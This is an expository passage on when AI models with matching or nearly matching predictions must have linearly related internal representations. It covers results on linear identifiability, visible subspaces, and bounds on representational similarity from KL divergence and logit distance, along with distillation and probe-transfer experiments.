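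Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, study models that score each possible output by a dot product, as most language models do at their last layer. Write s_A(x) for A's final state on input x, as a row, and w_A(t) for the output vector of token t, as a column. The probability of t is proportional to exp(s_A(x)w_A(t)). Dividing the probabilities of two tokens cancels the normalising constant, which leaves

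log [p(t | x) / p(u | x)] = s_A(x)(w_A(t) − w_A(u)).

If B gives the same probabilities, its states and output vectors must produce the same log ratios. Suppose both models have d units. Choose d pairs of tokens and collect the differences between their output vectors as the columns of two square matrices, D_A and D_B. Then s_A(x)D_A = s_B(x)D_B for every input. If both matrices are invertible,

s_B(x) = s_A(x)D_A D_B⁻¹,

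so an invertible linear map M = D_A D_B⁻¹ connects the final states exactly.

The requirement that such token pairs exist is called the diversity condition. It needs at least d + 1 tokens, which language models easily have. The smallest version of GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and 768 units.

M depends only on the two sets of output vectors, so in this ideal case we could compute it without paired inputs. This supports the earlier suggestion to choose a map between final layers so that the mapped states give the right scores with B's output head, instead of fitting the states themselves.

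The theorem also doesn't depend on how the models compute their states. Gorbett and Jana say its guarantee holds only for models with matching architectures, objectives and data, but the proof doesn't require these to match. Matching them only makes it more likely that two models will give the same probabilities.

Real models never agree exactly, so Roeder and colleagues tested how close trained networks come to the ideal case. Across four pretrained versions of GPT-2, last-layer states were much more correlated, as measured by SVCCA, than states from three earlier layers. This fits the theorem, but the four models have different widths and make different predictions, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. A better-controlled experiment used networks that learned to match the two halves of a photograph. The researchers kept the final state at 64 dimensions and varied the hidden layers from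 64 to 8,192 units. Networks with wider hidden layers had more similar final states. Because the final states were all the same size, the increase in similarity can't come from the statistical bias that affects comparisons of wide layers.

### Without diversity, only a subspace is determined

If the differences between output vectors do not span the whole space, some changes to the state leave every prediction unchanged. Suppose a model has three tokens, with output vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, −1). A state (u, v) gives them the scores u, u + v and u − v. Changing u shifts all three scores equally, so it has no effect on the probabilities. The states (5, 1) and (−200, 1) both give the tokens probabilities of about 24%, 67% and 9%.

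Another model could replace u with u³, or with any other function of the input, and still make identical predictions. A linear map between the two models would recover v perfectly but might fail on u, even if u held nearly all the variance.

*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) proves a general result of this kind. If a model's states span its whole activation space, its visible subspace is the span of the differences between its output vectors. If the states span only part of the space, the visible subspace is the span of those differences after they are projected onto that part. When two models give identical probabilities, an invertible linear map connects their states within the visible subspaces. Outside these subspaces, the states can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

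The subspace spanned by the differences between output vectors is privileged because later computation uses it, and it meets the conditions of the error bound exactly, with ε = 0. It can also be small. In an image classifier with ten classes and 512 units in its last hidden layer, it has at most nine dimensions. A map of rank nine is then enough to reproduce the predictions, even if the other dimensions have no counterpart in another network.

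The dimension of the visible subspace, called the effective complexity, must be the same in two models with identical predictions, even if the models have different widths. A model with 4,000 units can therefore match the predictions of one with 2,000 only if at least 2,000 of the larger model's dimensions do not affect its output.

For large language models, the same theory does not yield a small subspace at the final layer. These models usually have far more vocabulary tokens than hidden units, so the output vectors can easily span every direction. If they do, exact predictions depend on the whole state. A small subspace can then be enough only approximately, when the omitted directions change the probabilities too little to matter for the purpose.

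Marconato and colleagues also ask which linear properties models with identical predictions must share. One such property is that a linear probe on a text's state can predict how the model would answer "Is the text written in English?" They prove that either all such models have a given property or none do, provided the relevant directions lie in the visible subspaces. This gives a theoretical reason to expect some probes to transfer.

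The theory does not explain why researchers often find parallel differences between word vectors, such as "easy" to "easiest" and "lucky" to "luckiest", by plotting the main principal components. Under the theory, these differences need to be parallel only within the visible subspace, and large distortions elsewhere would dominate those components and hide the pattern. Either the visible subspace covers nearly the whole space in these models, or something about training keeps the distortions small.

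### Close predictions can hide different states

Exact agreement is impossible to achieve in practice, so it matters whether nearly identical predictions imply nearly matching states. The derivation above gives a formula for the mismatch. If r_A(x) and r_B(x) are the rows of log ratios for the chosen token pairs, then

s_B(x) − s_A(x)M = (r_B(x) − r_A(x))D_B⁻¹.

The inverse matrix can turn small disagreements into large differences between states. Suppose B's output vectors barely distinguish tokens along some direction, so that D_B shrinks differences along it by a factor of 100. The inverse then turns a disagreement of 0.05 in the log ratios into an error of 5 in the state. B's output head shrinks this error back to 0.05, so two final states can differ greatly along such a direction with little effect on the predictions.

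Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of closeness between predictions, can be small even when two models give some tokens very different log-probabilities. It averages the log ratio of the models' probabilities, weighted by one model's probabilities. If that model gives a token a probability of one in a million and the other gives it one in a trillion, their log-probabilities differ by 13.8, but the token adds only about 0.000014 to the divergence.

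*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, NeurIPS 2025) proves that the KL divergence between two models can be arbitrarily small even when no linear map matches their final states. In the paper's construction, each label has an output vector pointing in its own direction, and the states of inputs with that label cluster around it. The second model has the same clusters in a different order, so each label has different neighbours. Both models rank the same label first for every input but differ in which label they rank second.

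Lengthening the output vectors makes both models more confident, so their disagreement about unlikely labels matters less and less. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The states did not change, and their mean canonical correlation never rose above 0.001. Two models can therefore both come arbitrarily close to a perfect training loss and still have very different representations.

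Nielsen and colleagues found a similar rearrangement in image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 with two-dimensional final states. The truck cluster lay between the automobile and ship clusters in one classifier, and between the automobile and horse clusters in another. The two classifiers had almost the same loss (1.19 and 1.18) but a mean canonical correlation of only 0.55, so nearly equal loss doesn't guarantee similar states. Their predictions also differed substantially, with a KL divergence of about 1.13, higher than at the start of the simulation. Two dimensions leave little room for ten clusters, so the order of the clusters matters more than it would in a wide layer.

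### Stronger measures of closeness

To rule out such cases, the NeurIPS paper defines a log-likelihood variance distance, which counts unlikely labels as much as likely ones. It rescales each label's log-probability by how much that value typically varies, then measures how much the difference between the two models' rescaled values varies across inputs. It also makes a similar comparison across labels and takes the largest result.

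If this distance is at most δ, the dissimilarity between two d-dimensional representations is at most 2dδ, on a scale where 1 means no similarity. This guarantee is very weak in practice. For a 4,096-dimensional state, it is informative only if δ is below about 0.00012. Even with two dimensions, δ would have to be below 0.25, but it was about 1.55 for the two CIFAR-10 classifiers.

A simpler measure comes from Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*. Logits are the scores a model computes before turning them into probabilities. The logit distance is the root-mean-square difference between two models' logits, after centring the logits for each input. If this distance is q, the mean canonical correlation between the final states is at least

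1 − q²/(dμ),

where μ is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of the d directions in which they vary. An error about as large as μ could destroy one canonical correlation out of d, even though that direction contributes little to the logits.

KL divergence also bounds the logit distance if every probability is at least τ, but the bound is too loose to be useful. It allows the squared logit distance to be up to 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, τ can't exceed 1/50,000, so this factor is at least 23 million.

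Nielsen and colleagues tested the two measures by training student networks to imitate a teacher. In one experiment, the teacher classified bird images into 33 classes, and its ten-dimensional final state also encoded attributes such as crest colour. The students learned only from the teacher's outputs for the classes. The researchers then tested how accurately linear classifiers could predict the attributes from the students' states. Guessing would be right about 3% of the time.

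| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy | Mean canonical correlation with teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 91% | 92% | – |
| Student trained on KL divergence | 93% | 6% | 0.42 |
| Student trained on absolute logit differences | 92% | 75% | 0.99 |
| Student trained on squared logit differences | 92% | 72% | 0.99 |

All the students classified the birds about equally well, but only those trained on logits kept most of the attribute information. So two networks can agree on a task even when a probe that works on one recovers almost nothing from the other.

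The students trained on logits also ended up with a lower KL divergence from the teacher, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of closeness in KL divergence. The other student may have matched the teacher less well overall. Comparing students with equal divergence would separate the two explanations.

Nielsen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for single concepts. If a linear probe can read a concept from one model, a refitted probe can read it from the other. The refitted probe's error depends on the logit distance between the models and on how strongly the output vectors express the concept. A concept that strongly affects the logits can therefore transfer reliably even when parts of the state that affect them less do not.

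### Middle layers, tokenizers and training data

The theorems about final states compare probabilities for the same set of tokens, so they do not cover models with different tokenizers. Marconato and colleagues expect a similar result to hold for the tokens two models share but have not proved it.

Different training data are a problem mainly because they lead to different predictions. The derivation of M works one input at a time, so if two models make identical predictions on some inputs, the same M connects their final states on those inputs, even if their predictions differ elsewhere. In practice, models trained on different data are likely to assign different probabilities to improbable tokens even where their top predictions match, and these mismatches can correspond to large differences between states.

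Middle layers need a different argument because nonlinear computation separates them from the output. Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning*, give one for retrained copies of the same model. They assume that every optimal copy computes the same output and that the layers after the chosen one neither stretch nor shrink small distances by more than a factor of 1 + λ. A rotation or reflection and a shift then match the middle-layer states of two copies with an error of at most a constant times √(2λ + λ²). The error is zero if the later layers preserve distances exactly, but the bound grows quickly with λ. The square root is already 0.14 at λ = 0.01 and 0.46 at λ = 0.1.

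This condition is stricter than the one in the error bound, which needs only an upper limit on how much later layers amplify differences, so that similar states give similar outputs. Inferring similar states from similar outputs also requires a lower limit, because states could differ by any amount along a direction that doesn't affect the output. A network with a behavioural null space therefore violates the condition for its whole state, although it might still satisfy a version restricted to the directions it uses. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that their condition is hard to test, but point out that several common training techniques push networks towards preserving distances.

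Bello and colleagues propose a linear map between the middle layers of models with different sizes, but this is still a hypothesis. Their supporting argument assumes that both models activate the same features with the same strength on every input. If the strengths differ, as Bangachev and colleagues allow in their statistical account, one linear map generally can't correct all the differences, because there are more features than dimensions. It might still correct the differences in the few features that a particular task uses.
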